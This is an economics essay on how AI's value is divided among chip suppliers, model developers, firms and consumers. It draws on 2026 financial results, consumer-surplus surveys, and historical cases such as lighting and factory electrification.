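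They say the tightest constraint is in TSMC's production lines for N3-generation chips. AI processors took 9 per cent of that output in 2025, and the forecast they cite is for 60 per cent in 2026 and 90 per cent in 2027. NVIDIA and the largest cloud companies hold multi-year contracts with TSMC and the memory makers that a newcomer could not match quickly.

NVIDIA's accounts fit this description. For the quarter ending 25 October 2026, NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent, so it sold its products for about four times their direct cost. After research and other expenses, its operating profit was $77.5 billion, or 67 cents for every dollar of sales. The monopolist in the example also keeps two-thirds of its revenue, 40 out of every 60.

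Some of that profit is a normal return on years of risky investment, and some may come from a temporary shortage. Suppose factories could make only enough chips for 40 units of the service. Even competing chip suppliers could then charge 60, because 40 people will pay that much. New factories would bring the price down, whereas a monopolist would have no reason to let it fall.

Supply appears to be growing. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of the company's stock-market filing, reports that NVIDIA's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. It also reports that NVIDIA expects a gross margin of 71 to 72 per cent in the next quarter, a small fall from a very high level. The commitments could also keep capacity from competitors.

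Garicano and Saa-Requejo also observe that TSMC and NVIDIA ration their products instead of raising prices until demand falls to match supply. They infer that the suppliers are giving up revenue now to build a larger market. But rationing also probably shifts part of the scarcity rent to the cloud companies and developers that secured capacity early. If the chip supplier in the example charged 45 for chips that would fetch 60, whoever held the contracts would gain 15 a unit.

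AI users also don't yet pay for most of these rents. NVIDIA's operating profit in that quarter was almost three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI over roughly the same months. Much of the money for chips must have come from the cloud companies' other businesses, shareholders and lenders, who expect AI revenue to repay them later. If it doesn't, investors will have paid for much of NVIDIA's profits.

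The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sees risks to competition at every layer of the AI industry. Its 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, reports that in 2023 NVIDIA had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, and that the three largest cloud companies had 74 per cent of theirs. High fixed costs, economies of scale and long development times discourage new rivals. Cloud companies could bundle AI with services their customers already use, and owners of scarce data could refuse to share it.

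The OECD worries especially about companies that operate in several layers and can favour their own products. Such companies could help or hurt buyers. If the chip supplier and the developer in the bottom row of the table merged, the combined company would charge 60 instead of 80, because it would stop adding one margin to another. But a chip supplier that owned a developer might refuse to sell to competing developers. In the middle row's case, that could create a monopoly in both layers and remove the rivalry that makes models better.

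### Competition between model developers

Garicano and Saa-Requejo base their first thesis on how easily customers can switch suppliers. A business that sends text to a model and gets text back can change supplier by editing a setting, whereas people stay on Facebook because their friends are there. The business's data also usually stay on its own servers. They concede that a developer might pull ahead if heavy use improved its models, as Google's larger number of searches once improved its search engine. They think coding is one area where this could happen.

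Developers of language models usually charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, and their prices have fallen quickly. The OECD's price index, which adjusts for model quality, fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. Over the same period, the number of developers rose from 9 to 47. The number offering the best quality available at a particular price rose from two to eight, and a developer seldom holds such a position for more than a few months.

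A short lead over rivals limits how much of an improvement's value a developer can keep, even if it captures all of that value at first. In the simplified formula from the discussion of Nordhaus, an innovator's share is α*r* / (*r* + λ). Suppose α is 1, the discount rate is 10 per cent and rivals halve the developer's advantage every six months. Then λ is about 1.39 a year, and the developer keeps less than 7 per cent of the value.

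However, the price index alone doesn't show how much of a cost saving reaches buyers, because that also depends on how far the cost has fallen. If a price drops from 10 to 2 while the cost drops from 9 to 0.5, buyers are much better off, but the seller's margin has risen from 10 to 75 per cent of the price. The index also tracks the price per token, not per finished job. The OECD points out that AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, use far more tokens than a chatbot does. If the price per token falls by 80 per cent but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much, though the customer may be getting better work for the money.

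Open-weight models put another limit on prices. Their developers publish the trained model, so any cloud company can run it and compete to offer it near cost. These models have usually been some months behind the best closed ones. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that MiniMax M2.5, then the most used Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

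This limit is looser when the leading model is much better than the open one. Suppose that in the example an open model sells at its cost of 20 but is worth 10 less to every buyer than the leading model. The leader can then charge no more than 30. If the difference is worth 30, the ceiling is 50, and if it is worth more than 40, the leader can charge its monopoly price of 60. Anthropic could sell tokens at more than twenty times MiniMax's price, so some customers thought the better model was worth far more to them, and the open model only loosely limited what they could be charged.

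Egan and colleagues have the best evidence on how households choose. In their card data, only 20 to 45 per cent of paying customers across OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were still subscribed after a year. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, contrasts this with a median of 91 per cent for business software, although that figure measures retained revenue, not retained customers, and comes from a very different market.

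Customers may leave a service because a rival is just as good or because the service was not worth paying for. Only the first reason is evidence of competition between providers. In the data, switching also rises around the release of major models, and fewer people pay for several services at once now that each can do more. Both patterns suggest that providers are competing.

Somebody who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude may just be keen on AI, or may find that each makes the other more useful. To separate these motives, Egan and colleagues built a model of demand that follows the same people over time. If people who buy both are just keen on AI, the two services are close substitutes and their makers must compete on price. But if each service makes the other more useful, a price cut by one provider can help its rival.

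In the model, a general taste for AI explains most of the variation, and loyalty to a provider explains little. The estimated price elasticity of demand is about −4.6, so a provider that raised its price by 10 per cent would lose around 46 per cent of its paying users. By the standard formula, such a provider maximizes its profit with a margin of 1/4.6, or 22 per cent, of the price. For a $20 plan, that puts the price about $4.40 above the cost of serving one more customer. The single-price monopolist in the example has a margin of 67 per cent.

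These estimates support the conclusion about consumers' share of the surplus. That conclusion depends on models staying close in quality because, by the same estimates, customers care enough about quality that a provider well ahead of the others could charge much more. The result covers only the split between consumers and AI providers, so chip suppliers could still collect large rents.

The data also have limits. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, notes that the main analysis keeps only months in which a person made at least 20 card payments, which cuts the sample by more than half, to 82 million consumers. One of the study's four economists is a paid consultant to Fiserv, which supplied the data, though he states that the company did not direct the research. The study excludes people who use free versions, whose gains economists have to measure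 in other ways. It also excludes business purchases. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60 per cent of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 but only about 20 per cent of Anthropic's.

Business customers seem willing to switch as well. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) reports that many firms pay for both companies' products. It also cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic's share of what businesses spend on building models into their own software had risen from 24 to 40 per cent, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50 to 27 per cent. Shifts this large show that customers are not locked in. But a popular coding product helped drive Anthropic's growth, and if one company stayed ahead in such products, the condition that Egan and colleagues attach would not be met.

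Usage may also be concentrating. According to Fideres' *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accounted for about 85 per cent of the use of such models in 2025 and roughly 91 per cent in 2026. Three companies can still compete hard, as the Cournot example shows, but they pass on less of the gains than many firms would.

### Developers' revenues and margins in 2026

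At least one developer's margins improved sharply during 2026, when they should have stayed thin if competition passed every saving on to customers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public share sale, gave outsiders their first proper look at the company's finances.

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times that of a year earlier. Its revenue for each dollar spent on computing capacity rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) adds that the second quarter was the company's first with an operating profit, and cites media reports that revenue rose again in the third quarter, from $11.6 billion to $16.8 billion.

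OpenAI is growing too, but its operating loss still exceeds its revenue. Revenue rose by nearly 50 per cent in three months, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Over the same period, the operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). The loss per dollar of revenue therefore fell from about $1.50 to $1.09.

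| Company | Period in 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Quarter to 25 October | $115.8bn | +$77.5bn | +$0.67 |
| Anthropic | January to June | $16.3bn | +$1.6bn (adjusted) | +$0.10 |
| OpenAI | July to September | $10.0bn | −$10.9bn (adjusted) | −$1.09 |

The adjusted figures for Anthropic and OpenAI leave out pay in shares, which is a cost to the companies' owners. Anthropic's official loss for the half-year was $80 billion, but most of that came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, and very little came from its operations.

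The improvement at Anthropic does not show that customers are now paying it a rent, because a developer must pay the large cost of training a model before it can sell anything. In the earlier example, three Cournot rivals charge 40 for a unit that costs 20 to supply, and each earns 400 above its running costs. If each first had to spend 400 on training, the price would still be twice the running cost, but none would earn any rent. A fourth firm would stay out, because with four firms each would earn only 256, too little to cover training. A developer's revenue can rise quickly relative to its computing costs simply because more customers share the cost of training.

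The outcome depends on whether developers can ever stop spending. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think competition forces developers to put their revenue into the next model. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a leading model has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. Their precedent is EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI spent its earnings trying to stay ahead of imitators, and by 1980 it needed a rescue.

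Anthropic has made commitments on that scale, with $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity by Tully's count, 70 per cent of which it cannot cancel. Most of that money will go to the suppliers above it, which have larger margins. So far the accounts support the thesis about suppliers more clearly than the thesis about developers. Anthropic's profit of 10 cents per dollar of revenue, before counting pay in shares, is small beside NVIDIA's 67 cents, but it came after only two quarters of rapid improvement.

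Investors seem to expect larger profits from AI companies than they did in 2025. In August 2025, Smith argued in *Who will actually profit from the AI boom?* that competition would limit those profits. As evidence that markets agreed, he noted that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic together were worth less than $1 trillion. By October 2026, according to Tully, Anthropic alone expected to be valued at $1.8 to $2.0 trillion. Investors may have raised their estimate of how much value AI will create, how much of it developers will keep, or both.

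### Competition between firms that use AI

Cheap AI models lower household bills only if the firms that use them also compete. In a working paper, *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) use a mathematical model of the economy to study how AI changes that competition. Firms in the model differ in productivity and must pay a fixed cost to use AI, for example to reorganise production and train staff. At first, only the largest and most productive firms find this worthwhile.

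When AI becomes cheaper or better, the large firms that already use it cut their costs and take a bigger share of the market. At the same time, smaller firms that had held back start to use it and win some of that share back. While few firms use AI, the large firms' gains are bigger and sales become more concentrated. Once about 15 per cent of firms have adopted it, the smaller firms' gains are bigger and concentration falls.

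In a US Census survey covering November 2025 to January 2026, about 18 per cent of businesses reported using AI, so Firooz and colleagues expect its further spread to reduce concentration. In their model, however, the share of adopters is 15.2 per cent, almost exactly the level at which concentration peaks. A modest error in either number could mean that the United States has not yet reached the peak and that wider adoption would at first increase concentration.

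They also compared fewer than 90 US industries, using the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills as a sign of adoption. Between 2010 and 2018, in industries where this share rose by one standard deviation more than elsewhere, the leading firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was only 0.1 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The model predicts this pattern, but the comparison cannot show that AI caused it.

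Markups, the ratio of a firm's price to its cost, did not follow the same course. The same difference in adoption was associated with markups about 5 per cent higher in the earlier period and 4 per cent higher in the later one. In the model, if AI spreads because it gets cheaper to buy, large firms keep some of the saving and markups keep rising. If it spreads because it gets easier to install, markups eventually fall. Firooz and colleagues infer that AI has so far spread mainly because it got cheaper.

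If markups rise as costs fall, buyers receive less of the saving but may still receive some. If a firm's cost falls from 50 to 40 while its markup rises from 20 to 30 per cent, its price falls from 60 to 52, and buyers receive 8 of the 10 saved. Firooz and colleagues find that subsidising firms that use AI by about 3 per cent of their revenue would raise welfare, because firms with market power produce too little. But a single representative household owns every firm in their model, so profits return to the same people who pay the higher markups, and the calculation cannot show whether buyers who own no shares would gain.

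Evidence from individual firms is also mixed. An OECD study, *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), finds no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted older, non-generative AI. It reports that generative AI offers openings for smaller firms but also advantages for those that already have strong capabilities. But firms that patent AI inventions have raised their markups faster, and sales tend to be more concentrated where a few firms do most of the inventing.

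## What users gain beyond what they pay

Competition can push prices down a long way, sometimes to zero. Because GDP values goods and services at their prices, it then includes little of what buyers gain. Someone who would have paid 50 a month for a free service has a consumer surplus of 50 a month, but using the service adds nothing directly to GDP.

### The price of light

To compare output in different years, statisticians divide spending by a price index. If the index leaves out a fall in prices, the output figures leave out the gain. This happens most easily when people switch to a new product. Suppose an evening's light costs 10 from gas and 2 from electricity, so a household saves 8 by switching. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, describe how statisticians handled such a switch in the US consumer price index in the mid-1990s. They priced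 both products in the same month and treated the whole price difference as a difference in quality. The index would therefore have shown no fall in the price of light, because electric light would have been counted as worth a fifth as much as gaslight.

New products also entered the index late, cars in 1935 and video recorders in 1987. Video recorders had by then been selling in volume for about a decade. A new product's price usually falls fastest in its early years on the market.

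Nordhaus, whose estimate of innovators' profits appears above, avoided the problem by pricing light itself instead of lamps and fuel. As Tim Harford recounts in the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, Nordhaus burned 20 pounds of wood in an open fire and sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and measured the brightness of each with a light meter. He could then calculate how much light people in different periods got for the same amount of work.

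| Source of light | What 60 hours of work bought, in time from one modern bulb |
|---|---|
| Wood fire | 54 minutes |
| Tallow candles, 18th century | About 10 hours |
| Carbon-filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten bulb, 1920 | More than 5 months |
| Electric bulb, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, early 1990s | 52 years |

The amount of work needed to buy a given amount of light fell by a factor of about 500,000, partly because wages rose and an hour's pay now buys more of almost everything. Unadjusted for inflation, the price of light in 1992 was one three-hundredth of its price in 1800.

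An index that followed the price of fuel would have missed most of the improvement in lighting. According to HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now*, which uses Nordhaus's figures, an early gas lamp gave about 0.25 lumens per watt and a compact fluorescent bulb about 68, so the same energy produced some 280 times as much light. Nordhaus found that the price of light fell by 3.6 per cent a year relative to an index of energy prices, which compounds to roughly a thousandfold difference over nearly two centuries.

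These are the prices users paid, so they include any rents that lamp makers and power companies earned. Even with any such rents included, the price to users fell enormously.

Nordhaus then guessed how large the error might be for the whole economy. Official figures show real wages rising 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. His low estimate of the error makes the rise 40-fold, and his high estimate makes it 190-fold. The economist Charles Hulten checked these figures by working backwards from 1991, when disposable income in the United States was about $17,200 a person. The official figure implies that income in 1800 was about $1,300 a person in 1991 dollars. Nordhaus's two estimates imply $430 and $90.

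Bresnahan and Gordon find these figures hard to believe, because each extra lumen is worth less than the one before and because people in 1800, with their different tastes, would not have valued modern goods as we do. Light is also an extreme case, so the size of the error there is a poor guide to the error for food or housing.

### Paying people to go without

When a new product has a price, economists can estimate its value from what people buy. Jerry Hausman did this for a breakfast cereal, Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, by estimating the price at which nobody would buy it. That price was about twice the actual one, which implied a substantial consumer surplus even from a minor new product.

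This method does not work for a free chatbot, because there is no price to vary. A choice experiment instead varies how much money people are offered to go without the product. In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked American users of generative AI whether they would give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. They surveyed about 1,500 users in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026, in samples that matched the US population by age, gender and ethnicity.

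The share of people who refuse each sum forms a demand curve. Collis reports an earlier survey, from 2024, in which 56 per cent of users refused $1, 42 per cent refused $20 and 12 per cent refused $400. The median value is the sum that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the curve up to $500, so a user who would insist on $5,000 counts as $500.

The payment a person demands to give up a service measures her consumer surplus, because she also stops paying for the service. If she would pay at most 50 for a subscription that costs 20, a payment of 30 is enough to compensate her.

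| Generative AI in the United States | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Users | 98 million | 115 million |
| Users × mean × 12 months | $116bn | $172bn |
| Users × median × 12 months | $4bn | $16bn |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report the totals based on the mean. The *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford HAI gives $112 billion instead of $116 billion for the earlier year, because it counts 95 million users. A newer survey, on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so all the growth in those months came from new users.

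The $172 billion is roughly half a per cent of US GDP and more than ten times the total calculated from the median. Multiplying the median by the number of users does not give a valid total. If five people value a service at $0, $0, $10, $100 and $500, it is worth $610 to them altogether, but five times the median is only $50. The gap between the two totals does show how few people receive most of the gain. In March 2026, 12 per cent of users refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for $60 of the $124.50 mean, or nearly half.

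The rest of the curve is almost as uneven. A curve of the type the economists fitted, with their reported mean and median, implies that about 29 per cent of users would refuse $100 and that these users receive more than nine-tenths of the surplus. It also implies that about 17 per cent would refuse $500, but only 12 per cent did, so the mean may be somewhat too high. On the other hand, the $500 cap lowers the mean, and leaving everyone over 64 out of the count of users lowers the total surplus.

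How often people use AI predicts its value to them better than anything else in the data. Other things equal, the median value is about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. Income makes little difference, and the economists detected no effect from having a college degree. The gain among users therefore does not go mainly to the rich, although the 44 per cent of adults who did not use these tools receive none of it directly.

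### How far to trust the answers

Nobody in the AI surveys had to give anything up, and people may answer carelessly when nothing is at stake. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this concern but reply that any bias probably affects every survey in much the same way, which would make the estimated growth in value more reliable than the estimated level.

Researchers have studied the choices Facebook users make when offered real money to stop using it. *How much is social media worth?* describes auctions in which people bid the payment they would need to stop, under rules that made an honest bid the best strategy. Brynjolfsson (2025) reports an experiment with real consequences in which the median user required $37.76 to give up Facebook for a month, over three times the median for AI in 2026. These experiments show that people demand substantial sums to give up a free service when the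 offer is genuine. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list a similar test for AI as future work.

The blogger stevenc81 argues in *What AI is actually worth* that the true value is nearer $25 billion than $172 billion. The largest correction is for the form of the question, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The post cites a 2002 review in which they demanded, on average, seven times as much. Dividing $172 billion by seven gives about $25 billion.

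Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the same review. They asked about compensation because people already have access to AI, and they consider compensation the correct measure for something people already have. That is a good reason to use it for measuring what users would lose from a ban. But what users would pay is at least as reasonable a measure of how much better off they are than if AI had never arrived. Seven is probably too large a correction, though, because it is an average that includes environmental goods such as clean air, for which the gap between the two measures tends to be wider than for ordinary purchases.

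According to the same post, only about 5.6 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for a subscription. This is little evidence against the estimate that the average user values AI at $124.50 a month, because a user who turns down a $20 subscription still has the free version. Her refusal shows that the paid version is worth less than $20 more to her than the free one, but not how much she values having either.

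stevenc81 also halves the estimate on the ground that people could turn to search engines, Wikipedia or a rival chatbot. This correction is hard to justify. The question asked people to give up every AI tool, so rival chatbots were not available, and it left them the rest of the internet, so a sensible answer already allows for search engines. The average user had tried 2.6 AI products, which suggests that each provider is easy to replace. It doesn't suggest that people could easily replace all of them at once.

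Use at work is a more serious complication. Nearly half of the users surveyed in 2026 used AI in their jobs, and this added about $9 a month to the median value, other things equal. Some of them probably considered the extra hours they would have to work without it. Saving those hours benefits the worker, but the gain may not last if employers assign more work in response. And if AI lets an employee produce more for the firm to sell, GDP already includes the extra output, so adding the whole $172 billion to GDP would count some of the benefit twice.

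### Services that people would prefer did not exist

All these objections assume that a person who demands payment to give up a service is better off because it exists. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be false. In an experiment with real money at stake, the researchers asked more than 1,000 US college students about giving up TikTok and Instagram in several situations. A positive figure in the table is the payment students would need to go without the platform for four weeks, and a negative figure means they would pay to be rid of it.

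| Who gives up the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | $55 | $47 |
| The user, when the researchers also ask others to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone taking part on campus, as valued by users | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone taking part on campus, as valued by users and non-users | −$43 | −$9 |

A standard choice experiment measures only how much a student values having TikTok while others on campus still have it, and would put that value at $55 a month for each student who uses it. Yet the same students would on average pay $24 for nobody on campus to have it. They prefer having TikTok to being the only one without it, but they would like it even better if nobody had it. Among users who wished TikTok did not exist, the most common reason for staying on it was fear of missing out.

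Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that college students are not typical of all users. The averages also include many who would miss the platforms, and the result does not apply to every popular app. Only 5 per cent of the students would have preferred a world without Maps, compared with 57 per cent for TikTok and 58 per cent for Instagram.

Most uses of AI look more like Maps. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe does not make life worse for people who don't. But where people compete, one person's use of AI could leave non-users worse off. Suppose 100 people apply for one job, and an AI-written letter improves an applicant's chances only if the others write their own. Once everybody has the tool, each applicant might demand $10 to give it up alone, because she would fall behind. Those amounts add up to $1,000, but the applicants as a group have gained only the time saved on writing.

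The AI surveys asked people only about giving up their own access, so the results cannot be used to separate these cases. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their analysis of welfare is incomplete because it omits effects such as addiction, lost expertise and faster scientific discovery. Counting some of these effects would raise the total, while counting others would lower it.

### Comparing the value with revenue

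Several writers have used these estimates to work out how much of AI's value its makers keep. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an article by Collis and Brynjolfsson that compares $97 billion in consumer surplus in 2024 with about $7 billion in US revenue for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Collis concludes that about 93 per cent of the gains went to consumers.

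The ratio of consumer surplus to revenue depends heavily on which revenue is counted. For 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use $14.2 billion, a forecast of worldwide spending on generative AI models, which makes surplus about eight times revenue. stevenc81's post counts US spending more broadly, adding Menlo Ventures' estimate of $37 billion from businesses to roughly $12 billion from consumers, which makes surplus only 2.4 times revenue. For 2026, the post puts the ratio at about two to one, but it bases US revenue largely on companies' worldwide sales, so this ratio is probably too low.

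A better comparison is between what consumers gain and what they pay. In 2025, they gained a surplus of $116 billion and paid $12 billion, a ratio of nearly ten to one. If the blog's sevenfold correction is right, the surplus was about $17 billion, still 1.4 times what they paid.

Neither ratio measures the share of the gains that AI companies capture, because most of their revenue covers costs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their result as consistent with Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only a small share, but he measured rents, which are much smaller than revenue. OpenAI still runs at a heavy loss, so investors are paying for part of what its users gain, and they will not do so forever.

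If the survey answers are accurate, users could keep most of the gain even if prices rose. On a demand curve with the reported mean and median, ending all free access and charging everyone $20 a month would drive away more than half of users but reduce total consumer surplus by only about 9 per cent. The people who left would be those who valued AI least. The loss would be proportionally much larger if the heaviest users had exaggerated, or if companies found a way to charge them according to what AI is worth to them.

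Businesses accounted for about three-quarters of the US revenue in the blog's count for 2025, but the surveys were not designed to measure what businesses gain from that spending. Suppose an insurer pays an AI company $1 million and saves $5 million on handling claims. The remaining $4 million may go to policyholders, shareholders or staff. A policyholder asked how much money she would need to give up chatbots for a month would not count any saving on her insurance premium, because the premium would stay the same whether or not she gave them up. The comparison therefore leaves out the $4 million but counts the insurer's $1 million as revenue, which makes the AI company's share look larger. Even if people answer the surveys accurately, the ratio cannot show how the value created inside businesses is divided.

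## Why the technology pays only with other investments, and who can make them

An insurer that buys access to an AI model saves little until it has connected the model to its records, changed what its staff do and decided who checks the results. Economists call these investments complements because each makes the technology worth more. The public gains less when firms lack them, because much of the surplus is never created, and when they are scarce, because their owners can charge a rent for them.

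### Electric motors in American factories

The economic historian Paul David became interested in complementary investments because computers seemed to have done so little for productivity by the late 1980s. He compared computers with the electric motor, which also took decades to raise productivity.

A steam-powered factory had one engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. All the shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were running. A breakdown could stop the whole factory, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts.

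The first factories to go electric replaced the steam engine with a motor and changed almost nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old pulleys. Other factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so they could switch off the groups that were idle. This typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of production, so even a factory at the top of both ranges cut its costs by less than 1 per cent.

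The larger gain came from putting a separate motor on every machine, which engineers called unit drive. Without overhead shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, install travelling cranes and put up lighter buildings. In 1901, an engineering professor summarised reports from factories that had switched to electric drive. Many reported producing 20 or 30 per cent more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Reports from satisfied users probably exaggerate the typical gain, but even 5 per cent more output would have been worth several times the saving on coal.

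| Year | Electric motors' share of the power capacity driving machinery in US factories |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in the early 1880s. For about three decades afterwards, manufacturing output grew less than 1 per cent a year faster than inputs of labour and capital, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003). Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5 per cent a year faster.

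Manufacturers had a good reason to delay building electric factories. Suppose an old factory costs 80 a year to run and its owner has already paid for the building. A new electric factory would cost 60 a year to run and 30 a year to finance, so the owner saves 10 a year by keeping the old one. Once the old building wears out, another of the same kind would cost 110 a year to run and finance, and the electric factory becomes the better choice. Competition does little to hurry the change, since a newcomer with a total cost of 90 cannot undercut an established firm that will sell at anything above 80. David and Wright attribute most of the delay before the 1920s to old factories that still worked well enough. Power from the new regional electricity networks also became much cheaper only after about 1914.

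David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause. Output per unit of capital also rose more in the industries that electrified more. But the labour market had changed too. War and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to the general price level, were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade before. Employers hired more carefully, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright credit the surge to electrification and these labour-market changes together, so not all of it can be attributed to electric motors.

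David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, also warns against using the history of the electric motor as a timetable for computers. The spread of the two technologies matched closely on some measures, but he considers such matches more likely to be coincidences than signs of an identical process. The same caution applies to AI. A firm can try a chatbot without rebuilding its premises, so AI should spread faster, although retraining staff and rewriting procedures may take as long as they did with earlier technologies.

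### Investment that the statistics miss

Reorganising a business costs money long before it brings any in. Official statistics count a new building or computer as investment, but they omit most of what a firm spends on training staff or redesigning its procedures. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows that this omission makes productivity look too low while firms are adopting a general-purpose technology and too high afterwards, so the error forms a J when plotted over time.

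Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce goods worth 10 a year. For two years, ten of them reorganise the business instead of producing goods. This costs the firm 200 in lost output, and from the third year the new organisation earns a 15 per cent return on that sum, or 30 a year.

| Period | Workers producing | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Unmeasured investment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
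| Before | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Each of years 1 and 2 | 90 | 10 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Each year from year 3 | 100 | 0 | 1,030 | 0 | 1,030 |

Measured output per worker falls by 10 per cent and then rises to 3 per cent above where it began. True productivity does not change in this example. In the first two years the firm also produces a better organisation, which nobody counts as output. The later 30 is the return on that investment, but statisticians who do not know about the investment will attribute the return to greater efficiency. A useful technology would also bring real improvements, which the example leaves out to isolate the error.

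For growth rates, the model gives a simple formula:

true growth − measured growth = *m* × *s* × (*g*ᵢ − *g*ₖ).

Here *m* is the unmeasured investment that goes with each dollar of visible investment in the technology, and *s* is visible investment as a share of output. *g*ᵢ is the growth rate of that investment, and *g*ₖ is the growth rate of the stock it has built up. If *m* is 2, *s* is 1 per cent, investment is growing by 40 per cent a year and the stock by 25 per cent, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 5 per cent while the stock is still growing by 15 per cent, official figures overstate productivity growth by 0.2 points. The error disappears once investment and the stock grow at the same rate, even if firms keep making unmeasured investments.

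Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that by the end of 2017 US productivity was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figures showed, mostly because of unmeasured investment that accompanied software. They judged AI's effect at that time to be small but growing.

They cannot observe the missing investment, so they infer it from share prices. An older study they cite found that each dollar of computer equipment was associated with as much as $12 of a company's market value. They attribute such gaps mainly to complementary investments. But a company can also be worth more than its visible assets because investors expect it to earn a monopoly profit. If a firm with visible assets of 100 has a market value of 300, the other 200 may represent skilled staff and good procedures, or it may represent expected monopoly profit. The model rules out monopoly profit by assuming that firms are competitive.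 If some of the 200 is monopoly profit, the adjusted figures overstate both productivity and what the public stands to gain.

The early dip is also a real loss to buyers, not just a statistical error, because in the example they have 100 less to consume in each of the first two years. A dip doesn't prove that a recovery will follow, since a firm that reorganises badly loses output in the same way. David points out that some of the money spent in such a transition goes to approaches that fail. Productivity figures can therefore be disappointing in the early years whether or not the technology will transform the economy.

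### Who profits when an invention is easy to copy

In 1986 the economist David Teece asked why the inventors of successful products so often made little money from them. His answer, which he set out again in a revised version of the paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* (Teece), was that an invention can hardly ever earn a profit unless somebody also manufactures it cheaply, markets it and services it after the sale. Some of these complements are easy to find. For example, a company that designs running shoes can have them made with mostly standard equipment. Others are specialised, such as the repair shops that Mazda needed for its unusual rotary engine, and a rival cannot acquire them quickly.

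If imitators can copy the invention but not the specialised complements, the owners of the complements are in the stronger position because they can let the inventor and imitators bid against each other. Teece argues that a firm holding all of a necessary complement could take the entire profit. Adding buyers to his argument gives four cases.

| Who can make the invention | Many firms have the complements | One firm has the complements |
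|---|---|---|
| Many firms | Buyers gain most | The owner of the complements gains most |
| One firm | The inventor gains most | Inventor and owner bargain |

Copying therefore lowers prices only if the complements are plentiful too. Nordhaus found that firms keep little of the value of innovation on average, but some company can still get rich from a technology that is very easy to copy.

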